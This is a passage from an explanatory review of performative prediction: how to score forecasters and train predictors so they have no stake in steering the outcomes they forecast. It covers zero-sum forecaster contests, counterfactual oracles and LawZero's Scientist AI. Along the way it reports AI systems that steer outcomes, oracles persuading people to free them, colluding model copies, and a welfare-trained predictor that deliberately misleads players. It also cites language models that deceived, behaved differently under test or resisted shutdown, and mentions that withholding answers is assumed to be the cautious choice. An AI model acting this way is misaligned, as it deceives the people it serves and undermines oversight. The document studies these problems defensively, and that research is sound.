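But the forecaster has no reason to be accurate as long as the manager makes the right choice. Reporting 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B earns as much as reporting the truth. The manager in effect gets only a recommendation, which isn't enough if she also needs to know how likely a delay is.

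Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small payment for accuracy:

payment = value of the outcome + Δ × accuracy score.

The value and the accuracy score both run from 0 to 1, and Δ is smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions. In the hiring example that difference is 0.25, so the manager could set Δ to 0.2 and use 1 minus the Brier score as the accuracy score.

| Forecasts for A and B | Developer hired | Expected value | Expected accuracy payment | Total |
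|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | A | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 and 0.25 | A | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The forecaster now does best by getting A hired and being honest about A's chances. The forecast for B can still be wrong, as long as it doesn't change the decision.

The limit on Δ matters when two actions are almost equally good. Suppose B charges so much less that hiring B is worth 0.49 to the manager, compared with 0.50 for A. By steering her towards B, the forecaster then loses 0.01 in value but gains 0.0125 in accuracy. A manager who sets Δ too high doesn't lose much, though. The accuracy payment can never exceed Δ, so the forecaster will never steer her to an action worse than the best one by more than Δ.

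The Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success, the payment that kept the software engineer from sabotaging the launch, needs no such limit. It also makes an honest forecaster prefer the action most likely to succeed. But this works only if success is all the decision maker wants.

For most decisions, the hard part is putting a value on every outcome. The hospital would have to decide how much an extra month of life is worth compared with severe side effects. Hudson adds that the method can fail if an outcome changes what the decision maker values, or her ability to report it. For example, a forecaster whose pay depends on a customer's satisfaction has a reason to recommend whatever makes the customer easy to please.

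### Paying only for the error

If a forecaster reports probability p and the true probability is r, the expected Brier loss is (p − r)² + r(1 − r). Only the second term gives the forecaster a reason to steer the outcome, so Boeken and colleagues propose removing it and scoring the forecaster only on (p − r)².

Nobody observes r directly, but the decision maker can estimate the gap if the same forecast covers several cases. If a share m of n cases succeed, the charge is

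(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for luck, because even a perfect forecast rarely matches a small group's results exactly. Suppose the school announces 0.6 to ten students and seven pass. The charge is 0.01 − 0.023, or about −0.013, so the forecaster gets a small bonus. Over many groups, the average charge equals the true squared gap. Two cases per group are enough to make honesty optimal on average, but individual payments are then very noisy.

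This method also works for a single forecast that influences people directly, if a correct forecast exists. For the stronger group of students, announcing 1.0 had a lower Brier loss than announcing the correct forecast of 0.6. When the school penalises only the gap, the penalty is 0.04 for announcing 1.0 and zero for announcing 0.6.

However, the forecaster no longer has a stake in which action the decision maker takes. In the hiring example, a forecaster's expected charge is zero whether it tells the truth or lies about A to get B hired, so even a tiny kickback from B would make lying more profitable. The newspaper in the bank-run example would likewise have no financial reason to choose the correct forecast that saves the bank.

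The method is also limited because it needs repeated cases. A school can give the same forecast to ten similar students, but a manager who hires one developer for one project sees only one result.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson drops the assumption of a single forecaster. Two or more forecasters report on every action, and each earns

own score − average score of the others.

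The forecasters' payments always add up to zero. If the manager hires a developer whose work is easy to predict, every honest forecaster's score rises by the same amount, so none of them gains. A forecaster who lies about the developer the manager hires still loses money.

The manager also needs a rule for handling disagreement, such as believing the most favourable forecast for each action and then taking the action that looks best. Suppose one forecaster reports the truth, 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, while a rival reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B. The manager believes the 0.5 and hires A. The liar's expected Brier loss is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar loses 0.09 and the honest forecaster gains 0.09. If the manager had believed the lie and hired B, both would have scored zero, because they agreed about B.

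Exaggeration also fails. A forecaster who claims that B has a 0.9 chance will get B hired, but then loses about 0.42 to a rival who reported 0.25.

The proof that the manager always ends up with the best action starts from the fact that honesty is safe. Whichever action she takes, an honest forecaster can't expect a lower score than any rival. Everyone can therefore guarantee an expected payment of at least zero, and since the payments add up to zero, everyone must earn exactly zero in equilibrium. This rules out two kinds of lie:

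- If someone has made the chosen action look better than the best action really is, a rival can report that action honestly without changing the choice, and earn more than zero.
- If someone has understated the best action, a rival can report it honestly, get it chosen, and again earn more than zero.

Neither situation can be an equilibrium, so in equilibrium the manager takes the best action and every forecaster is honest about it. The argument for the second case depends on the manager believing the most favourable report. If she believed the least favourable one, two forecasters could both keep reporting 0.2 for A, because neither could get A hired by telling the truth.

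Hudson proves that the manager can average the forecasts, rather than ignore half of them, if there are exactly two forecasters and she ranks uncertain prospects consistently, as anyone who maximises expected value does. With more forecasters, she can pick one at random and follow that forecaster's advice.

Forecasts for actions not taken can still be wrong, but only within limits. Suppose candidate A's true chance of success is 0.5 and candidate B's is 0.4, and one forecaster reports 0.1 for B. A rival could report 0.51 for B, get B hired, and outscore the first forecaster, because the rival's error is 0.11 and the first forecaster's is 0.3. Under the Brier score, no forecaster can safely misstate an action's chance of success by more than the difference between its true chance and the best action's.

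A manager can get honest forecasts about every action she finds acceptable by randomising a little among those actions. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires her to risk a terrible action. She could instead get strict honesty about every action by always choosing one on which the forecasters disagree, but this is less safe because a trivial disagreement about a terrible option could lead her to take it.

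Competition also makes long lists of actions manageable. The manager can split the list in half, ask what will happen if she continues with each half, keep the better one and repeat. This finds the best of 1,024 actions in ten comparisons. She needs only one comparison if she first asks another forecaster which action she will end up choosing, then compares that action with all the rest.

Hudson also proves that this kind of competition is the only way a symmetric scoring rule can make honesty work like this whatever the decision maker prefers. The rule must give each forecaster their own proper score minus the average of the others' scores, possibly plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Designers therefore can't expect ordinary rewards for accuracy to produce this kind of honesty.

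Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training was designed to reward the networks for influencing a simulated decision maker. Networks trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. But after some early progress, their accuracy across all actions fell sharply, and the decision maker's gains levelled off at about the same time. When each network instead competed against a copy of itself, accuracy across all actions kept improving and the decision maker did better.

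In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same network reduced steering further and faster than taking away the reward for it. Competition between identical copies did no better than taking away the reward. Hudson tentatively suggests that small disagreements give the more accurate version an incentive to get a neglected action chosen.

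The experiments confirm that the method works when training follows the incentives closely, but they provide little evidence about how large predictive models would behave in real decisions.

### Collusion and unequal information

Competing forecasters might agree to lie together. If both report 0.2 for A, the manager hires B and each forecaster earns zero, as they would if both were honest. They can't jointly profit from the contest by lying, because their payments always add up to zero. But if B's friends bribe them both, they can lie without losing any of their payment. Either forecaster could still gain 0.09 by secretly telling the truth, so the agreement will hold only if the bribe is worth more than that or they can punish whoever breaks it.

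Larger groups are also hard to corrupt through collusion. An honest forecaster with full information never expects to score below the others, so colluders can't profit at that forecaster's expense. Cooperation may even help when the manager averages the forecasts of three or more people, because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson proves that the manager chooses the best action if forecasters can form groups, because everyone except the liar can act together to correct the average and share the profit.

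Unequal information is a more serious problem, because the theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose one forecaster knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both developers. This forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25 whoever gets the job, so the comparison no longer cancels the gain from steering. If the manager averages the forecasts, an informed rival who reports the truth gets A hired and earns zero. If the rival instead reports 0.2 for A, the averages become 0.35 for A and 0.375 for B, so the manager hires B and the rival earns 0.0625, the same amount a single forecaster would gain from this lie.

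The best response is to use forecasters with similar information, such as copies of one AI model. In Hudson's experiments, small differences between two versions of a network did not lead to dishonesty. But copies may find it easier to collude. A copy that predicts the other will do whatever it does has no incentive to stop colluding, because it predicts that the other would become honest too. Letting forecasters see each other's reports and revise their own might even out their information, but it would also let them mislead each other in the early rounds.

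If forecasters earn zero on average, the decision maker will also need to pay them a flat fee to take part. The fee doesn't affect what they report once they have entered.

### Scoring against something the decision can't change

A forecaster has no reason to influence a decision if the payment doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) uses this idea to avoid random choices. The decision maker has private evidence about one of the options, such as the manager's notes from interviewing a developer. She asks the forecasters to predict that evidence, pays them according to their accuracy, and then chooses whichever option looks best.

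In the simulations, each private signal is right two thirds of the time. If success and failure are equally likely beforehand, a forecaster with a favourable signal about a developer should put the chance of success at 2/3, but the chance that the manager's signal about that developer is also favourable at only 5/9 (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3). The manager therefore has to convert forecasts of her signal into forecasts of success. Forecasters also gain less from being informed. Reporting 5/9 instead of 1/2 improves the Brier score by about 0.003 on average, one ninth of the gain from using the same signal to forecast the actual result.

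In a simulation, three forecasters and a decision maker learned over about five million rounds to choose as well as an ideal statistician who could see all their signals. The method requires the signals to be independent of one another given the true quality, and the forecasters must not find out the decision maker's signal. If she has no signal of her own, she can give one forecaster a share of her gains in return for one and have the others predict it, but she then has to stop the forecasters from colluding.

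The methods compare as follows for a decision maker who wants the best action:

| Method | Does she get the best action? | Is the forecaster honest about actions not taken? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice with weighted scores | Usually | Yes | Some chance of every action, and sometimes very large payments |
| Share of the value, plus accuracy | Yes | Not necessarily | A value for every outcome |
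| Charge for the estimated error | No guarantee | Not necessarily | Several cases with the same forecast |
| Zero-sum contest | Yes | Within limits | Forecasters with the same information |
| Prediction of private evidence | Yes, given the available signals | Yes | Independent evidence that the forecasters can't see |

All of these methods assume that the forecaster can't tamper with the result used to calculate the payment. That assumption can fail when a language model reads an adviser's report and later judges whether the advice was good. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) gives the example of a company that asks several providers for plans to move a computer system. If the same model reads the plans, chooses a provider and decides whether the job went well, a persuasive plan can win the contract and also improve the grade the job receives.

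Della Penna proposes letting advice influence the decision while keeping it from directly influencing the label, the recorded result that determines the adviser's pay. The company could grade the work with hidden tests or later audits, without showing the grader the provider's account. The company still needs one of the methods above to remove the incentive to steer it towards a predictable option, but the separation keeps the grading process from undoing that method's effect.

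Imperfect separation has a price. Let ε be the most that the actual grading process can differ from a clean one in the probability it gives to any set of results, and let L be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payments. Della Penna proves that a lie which would cost the adviser m under clean grading still costs at least

m − 2Lε.

If L is 1, m is 0.10 and ε is 0.03, a forecaster still loses at least 0.04 by lying. If ε is 0.06, the forecaster may gain by lying. The factor of 2 is needed because a biased grader can both mark down an honest report and reward a dishonest one that fits the bias.

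Paying more helps only if the grading is clean enough. A cost of 0.04 would not deter an adviser with an outside interest worth 0.06 in the decision, but doubling the payments would raise the cost to 0.08, more than the interest is worth. When ε is 0.06, however, doubling the payments can double the profit from manipulation.

A company can also grade each adviser against the other advisers' reports, as long as it leaves out the adviser's own. Della Penna compares this with grading everyone by the group's joint conclusion, in a stylised case where payments range from 0 to 1 and each adviser's signal is right 70 percent of the time. If the company uses the joint conclusion, honesty earns at most 0.10 more than lying with 11 advisers and at most 0.0014 more with 51, because a single report rarely changes the conclusion. If the company compares each adviser with the majority of the others, honesty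 earns about 0.32 more with 11 advisers and 0.40 more with 51. This assumes that the advisers don't collude or share the same mistakes.

Where clean grading is possible but expensive, the company can use it on a random sample of cases. If ε is 0.06 and m is 0.10, auditing slightly more than one case in six is enough to make the lie unprofitable for an adviser with no outside interest. The adviser's report must not affect which cases are sampled, or advisers will lie only where they expect no audit.

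## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in its effects?

The payments described so far all assume a forecaster that wants a high score. A designer who trains a model may instead be able to train it without ever rewarding it for the effects of its forecasts. Ordinary training on past data seems to do this already, because it treats the outcomes as given.

Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to steer all the same:

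- The model may search. Designers may build a search procedure into it, or it may learn one, and then compare possible forecasts by the score each would earn. If the search counts the effects of the announcement, it will prefer 1.0 to 0.6 for the original class of students.
- Something other than the training algorithm may select models that steer, as when a school keeps whichever version has the lowest error in use, or customers buy the most accurate forecasts.
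- The model may generalise in an unintended way. "Report the chance of the outcome" and "choose the forecast that will score best" fit historical data equally well. They come apart only when the model can influence the outcome.
- Developers may build powerful models without gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters behind most current training. The reassuring argument about past data may then not apply.

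### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effects of selection between models. They call an incentive hidden if a model would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

In one test, a model predicts two random numbers each round, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so the best honest prediction for each is zero. But whenever the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round is exactly zero. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an average loss of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the loss on that number but removes the loss on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

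Models trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned this trick, because the gain arrives one round after the prediction that causes it. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Models that happened to predict more than 0.5 had lower losses, so they were copied more often. Large populations often learned the trick, even though the loss function had not changed.

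The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round, so a program that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The training counted only the current reward, so the program should have defected, but with population-based training it often cooperated, again following the longer-term incentive.

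Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed this test without any selection between models. In three of five runs, the program cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting, and its estimates of the two moves' values ended up about equal. Training a model only on its immediate reward therefore does not guarantee that longer-term incentives stay hidden.

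Krueger and colleagues rotated the models among several copies of the environment, so that if one model's prediction steered its environment, a competing model got the benefit. This brought behaviour in both tests close to normal, although up to 20 percent of moves were still cooperative in small populations with selection after every round.

Rotation did not work in a simulated news site where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Selection made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the audience faster. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, so a weak model might pass a safety test that a stronger version would fail. The simulation assumes that recommendations influence users, so it shows how selection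 can exploit that influence but not how much influence real news sites have.

There is little direct evidence that trained forecasters steer outcomes. Hudson's networks learned to do so, but their training deliberately rewarded it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites recent tests in which language models deceived people, changed their behaviour when they detected a test, or resisted shutdown. Those tests concern assistants and agents, not forecasters whose predictions can change the outcomes they are scored on.

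### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. They assume the worst case, an oracle so capable that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to set it free, and look for a reward that gives the oracle nothing to gain from such an answer.

In their counterfactual oracle, chance decides what happens to each answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read what it wrote. Occasionally an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with the actual result. The reward is

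R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer with readers earns nothing, whatever it leads them to do. An answer that earns something has no readers, so it can't affect the outcome, and honesty is again the best policy.

The oracle therefore predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction. It would announce 0.7 for the student whose teacher privately put the chance of passing at 0.7, even though that figure stops being accurate once the student hears it.

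Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a published forecast, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

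Heitzig objects that anyone who reads a counterfactual answer already knows that its premise is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes the wrong world. That may still be the right world for a warning to describe. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because somebody acts on them. A forecast of how an epidemic would develop if nobody read the forecast can be useful to a health minister, but a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare needs to know what will happen after the minister publishes it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so users would not lose any answers.

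The design also restricts which questions people can ask. An oracle can learn whether a new treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer has been erased. Users must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting what happens when people read the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, people must ask it a hundred questions, on average, for each one it learns from.

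Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that must choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This limits how much the oracle can manipulate its readers, but they still read every answer, and the oracle's score still depends on the outcome. If it names the share that will rise most next week, investors may make the prediction come true by buying that share.

### Training without feedback from consequences

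A counterfactual oracle still maximises a reward, and its safety depends on keeping that reward independent of anything it can influence. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a predictor that never acquires goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of a predictor with goals using the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

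LawZero's Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate established facts from claims, so "the Earth is flat" appears only as something a certain source said. This should lead the Predictor to explain what people write instead of imitating their writing and the goals behind it. The ideal answer to every question is the Bayesian posterior, the probability implied by a starting assumption (the prior) and a fixed set of data.

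The central requirement is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in the training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the real or expected effects of releasing its answers. This applies beyond the loss function, so developers also can't choose between saved versions of the model by their error after release. That kind of selection revealed hidden incentives in the experiments above. Developers may add observed effects to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records. Doing this over several runs amounts to retraining, so the Predictor could still settle on forecasts that its own influence has made true.

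The Predictor can still forecast its own influence. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe training questions of the form "if you were to answer q, how likely would the event be?" For the original class of students, the correct reply is 0.3 + 0.5q. Separate code, which LawZero calls the scaffold, selects the answer to release. It can search for a value of q that equals the probability predicted if q is the answer, which here is 0.6. The Predictor gets no reward for favouring one value of q over another.

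Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem. Past data show only what happened after the forecasts that were released. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

### Steering without a single wrong forecast

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically and give an example that shows why accuracy checks are not enough. A marker starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right in each round. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25 and 75 percent.

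Suppose a predictor announces 75 percent when the marker is below 10, 25 percent when it is above 10, and 50 percent when it is at 10. All its forecasts are correct, and together they push the marker towards 10 and keep it nearby.

Consequence invariance rules out the steering predictor. It requires a predictor's answers to stay the same when we swap possible futures that are equivalent given the past and the prior. Left and right are interchangeable here, so the announced chance of a step right from 5 must equal that of a step left from −5, but the steering predictor announces 75 percent for the first and 25 percent for the second.

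But a predictor that always pushes the marker back towards 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. The test catches only goals that treat interchangeable futures differently. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior passes, and they require the training process to respect the same symmetries. They concede that this is hard to verify from a model's behaviour, and they leave open exactly how the formal property relates to the plain ban on feedback from consequences.

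### What the proof covers

The posterior is where training is heading, but the model might become dangerous on the way there. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the risk of a named harm by more than a set amount, even behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers. They prove that at any step of training

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

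The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes a limit on C. Nobody can calculate C or R directly, but consequence invariance gives an informal reason to expect C to be small, since no training signal pushes towards the dangerous predictors.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose that, to cause such harm, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10 to the power of −20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, one mistaken belief about what harms people could cause all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors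 could be much less rare if the loss barely penalises the errors that matter. Researchers could disprove a low estimate of R by finding dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

The safety case also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to favour a particular outcome, and that an ideal Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough. It measures risk by what the data imply, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

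### Objections and replies

One objection is that a sufficiently capable system trained to minimise prediction error will learn to influence whatever it predicts. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, so influencing the world can't lower its loss. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes long-term plans harder to carry out.

This deals with selection better than with unintended generalisation. A model that had learned to choose whatever will score best would do just as well on the fixed data, but to steer the scaffold it would have to misreport what different announcements would do. The reply is again that predictors whose errors serve a harmful plan are rare at every level of loss, but nobody has measured how rare they are.

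A reader commenting on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier paper about the design, argues that a powerful system will probably form hypotheses about itself. The reader says something equivalent to persistent goals could then arise wherever the system's model of the world differs from reality, even if it has no hidden aims. The 2026 design doesn't depend on preventing the Predictor from forming such hypotheses, since the Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers. But the theorem compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the real world, so it doesn't settle this objection.

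The Predictor might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. LawZero's design includes an Explainer that writes out the steps of an argument in ordinary language, while the Predictor estimates how likely each step is to be true. A misleading argument should produce inconsistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, because some information in the network may never be expressed in words.

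A system that never acts may also be slow to learn what causes what. The employer faced the same problem when deciding whether to reward contributions to open-source software. The Predictor can learn from other people's experiments, since its data include measurements and medical studies, but it can't choose the next one unless someone builds it into a larger system that chooses experiments.

### Choosing among answers that would all come true

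Even if a predictor has no incentive to steer, the system must still choose which fixed point to announce. Bengio and colleagues give this choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as choosing the answer with the lowest predicted harm. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all come true, the scaffold would announce 0.1 under that criterion.

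If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can release the answer with the smallest error, but this can lead to a worse outcome for the person being scored. At the school that tutors only students whose announced chance of passing is below 0.5, an announcement of 0.5 misses by 0.1, because the student gets no tutor and passes with probability 0.4. An announcement just below 0.5 misses by about 0.3, because the student gets a tutor and passes with probability 0.8. The scaffold therefore announces 0.5, which gives the student half the chance of passing that the lower announcement would.

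Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom to choose between answers. The proposed remedy is to report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C. The reported set must satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

A reader may narrow the set and act on the narrower version. The condition requires that whatever happens next still be in the set, and that every value in the set result from some such reading. Requiring only that f(C) lie in C would be too weak. In the start-up founder example, the single values 0.1 and 0.9 would both pass, and so would the useless answer "anywhere from 0 to 1".

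A larger set allows more readings and therefore at least as many possible outcomes, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest suitable set exists. To find it, the oracle starts with the probability that would result if it gave no answer. It adds the results of announcing that value, then keeps adding the results of announcing any combination of the values found so far, along with any limits these values approach.

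In Heitzig's model, the founder has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle announces nothing. Announcing 0.4 discourages investors and lowers her chance to 0.31, announcing 0.31 lowers it to 0.23, and the sequence continues down to 0.1. The sequence never reaches the optimistic answers, 0.8 and 0.9, because it starts below the tipping point at 0.8. The minimal answer therefore excludes them. It covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40.

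An even-handed version of the rule starts from the silent baseline and all three self-fulfilling forecasts, and reports a range from 0.10 to 0.90. In the model, the founder reacts to the midpoint of the reported range, but a wide range also unsettles her, which pulls her chance of success back towards 0.4.

| What the oracle announces | Her chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
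| The minimal answer (0.10 to 0.40, with gaps) | 0.22 |
| The even-handed answer (0.10 to 0.90) | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |

The designer must still choose a rule, even though the oracle has no choices left. The even-handed rule gives the founder nearly twice the chance of success that the minimal rule does, but Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. The minimal answer also depends heavily on the baseline. If the founder's chance without a forecast were 0.85, the same procedure would end at 0.9. The even-handed answer avoids this dependence, but it is so wide that she learns little from it.

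Applying either rule requires knowing how people would react to every set the oracle might announce, but only their reaction to the set it does announce can be observed. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict these reactions and having a separate search choose the set, much like LawZero's split between Predictor and scaffold. The rule could then replace the scaffold's discretion in choosing among fixed points, but the scaffold would have to release a set instead of a single number.

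### Honest answers in the service of a goal

An honest predictor can also make steering easier for whoever uses it. Suppose the Predictor correctly forecasts the pass rate that would follow each announcement the school could make. If the school's code then picks the announcement with the lowest expected Brier loss, it will announce 1.0 to the stronger group and 0 to the weaker one, just as a tool trained to steer would. The goal behind the steering is in the school's code rather than in the Predictor, so an auditor can at least read it.

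LawZero plans to use its Predictor within goal-seeking systems. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that interviewed Bengio on its podcast, the near-term plan is to attach it to existing AI agents as an independent filter. The podcast's host, Wiblin, says one longer-term aim is to use it as an agent. The 2026 safety case covers only the Predictor's own hidden goals, not agents built on top of it or people who misuse it.

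A guardrail blocks what its designers specify. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, and a 30 percent chance that releasing the first estimate would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds that estimate. The Predictor can assess whether an action would violate a moral principle, but the principle doesn't guide its behaviour, so people have to write any concern for the outcome into the scaffold.

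The guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of not answering, and Bengio and colleagues assume that not answering is the cautious choice. That assumption may be wrong in a hospital, because a doctor who gets no forecast still has to decide whether to treat the patient.

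## What should a designer optimise instead of accuracy?

LawZero's Predictor leaves any concern for the outcome to whoever writes the scaffold, so someone still has to decide what the system should aim for. The obvious alternative to accuracy is welfare, which is the value of outcomes to the people affected, according to a stated measure. For the two groups of students, a simple measure is the share who pass. A school that maximised this share would announce a prediction of 1.0 to everyone, and the pass rate would be 80 percent in the stronger group and 70 percent in the weaker group.

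The school could also pursue both aims by minimising

Brier loss − w × pass rate,

where w is the weight it gives to a pass. For the weaker group this equals 0.2 + 0.1p − w(0.2 + 0.5p). The best announcement is 0 if w is below 0.2 and 1.0 if w is above it, so even a modest weight on passing reverses the harm that the accuracy objective did. But the forecast of 1.0 is then wrong by 0.3, and it helps only while students believe it, so a designer who cares about welfare has to care about trust as well.

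### Forecasting who will cooperate

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies this link in a collective-risk game, a simple model of problems such as containing an epidemic. Each player decides whether to give up some money to help prevent a shared disaster. If too few contribute, everyone risks losing what they started with.

Suppose ten players have $100 each, cooperating costs $20, and the group needs at least five cooperators to be safe. If it falls short, there is a 40 percent chance that everyone loses the $100. With exactly five cooperators the group keeps $900, and with none it can expect to keep $600. But a player gains by cooperating only if exactly four others do, because the $20 then removes an expected loss of $40. A player should therefore cooperate if the chance that exactly four others will is above one half (20/40).

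A predictor publishes a forecast of what each player will do. Players weigh it against their own expectations and update their trust after every round by Bayes' rule:

new trust = τF / (τF + (1 − τ)E).

Here τ is the player's current trust, and F and E are the probabilities that the forecast and the player's expectation gave to what the neighbours actually did. Suppose a player with a trust of 0.5 expects a neighbour to cooperate with probability 0.8, while the forecast gives a probability of 0.4. If the neighbour defects, trust rises to 0.75. If the neighbour cooperates, trust falls to 0.33.

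Suppose all ten players trust the predictor completely. A forecast that names five of them as cooperators is accurate, because each of those five sees that the group needs their cooperation and each of the others sees that it doesn't need theirs. A forecast that nobody will cooperate is just as accurate, but it leaves the group $300 worse off.

Retraining on past behaviour nearly always leads to a forecast that nobody will cooperate, which then comes true. Suppose there are ten players and at least five must cooperate to succeed. If the first forecast predicts eight cooperators, everyone feels free to defect, so the next forecast is zero and stays there. If it predicts three, everyone defects because they think the threshold is out of reach. If it predicts four, the other six players each see a chance to be the fifth and cooperate. The next forecast predicts that those six will cooperate,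 and then nobody does. Only a first forecast of exactly five leads to success. If every first forecast from zero to ten is equally likely, retraining fails ten times out of eleven. With 1,000 players and a threshold of 500, it fails 1,000 times out of 1,001. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that, with N players, the probability of reaching zero cooperators within two rounds is at least 1 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

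The theorem assumes complete trust, a single group, and players who cooperate only when their own contribution is decisive. People who cooperate out of habit or principle would make the collapse less likely. The theorem therefore proves that searching for stable, accurate forecasts can produce the worst outcome, but we can't infer from it how often this happens to real forecasters.

In that example a forecast could be both accurate and good for the group, but sometimes no forecast can be both. Suppose three people stand in a row, each person's group is that person plus any neighbours, and a group succeeds if two thirds of its members cooperate. The people at the ends have groups of two, so both members must cooperate. The middle person's group has three members and needs only two cooperators, so the middle person would rather let the other two cooperate. All three groups succeed only if the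 forecast misleads the middle person into thinking that one neighbour may defect.

Góis and colleagues worked out the best policy in this setting for a predictor designed to maximise the number of groups that succeed. In one version, the predictor misleads the middle person until trust runs low. It then correctly forecasts a round in which everybody defects. All the groups fail in that round, but the correct forecast restores trust, and the predictor can mislead again.

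Another simulation placed 20 players on a network where a few people have many connections, with the same relative costs and risks as in the ten-player example. A neural network trained for accuracy predicted perfectly, but players cooperated very little unless the threshold was only 20 or 30 percent. Letting it take players' reactions into account made no real difference. A neural network trained for welfare avoided this collapse in cooperation at all but the highest thresholds, but its forecasts were less accurate. Training for both aims at a threshold of 50 percent produced a range of compromises, in which accuracy fell as group success rose.

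The welfare-trained network did better because it could calculate how each change in a forecast would affect the players' choices and their future trust. When the researchers removed the effect on trust from the calculation, cooperation peaked at about 0.4 and then fell to about 0.1. But the network had the exact rule the simulated players used to make decisions, and nobody has such a rule for a real public.

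### When sellers react to the buyer

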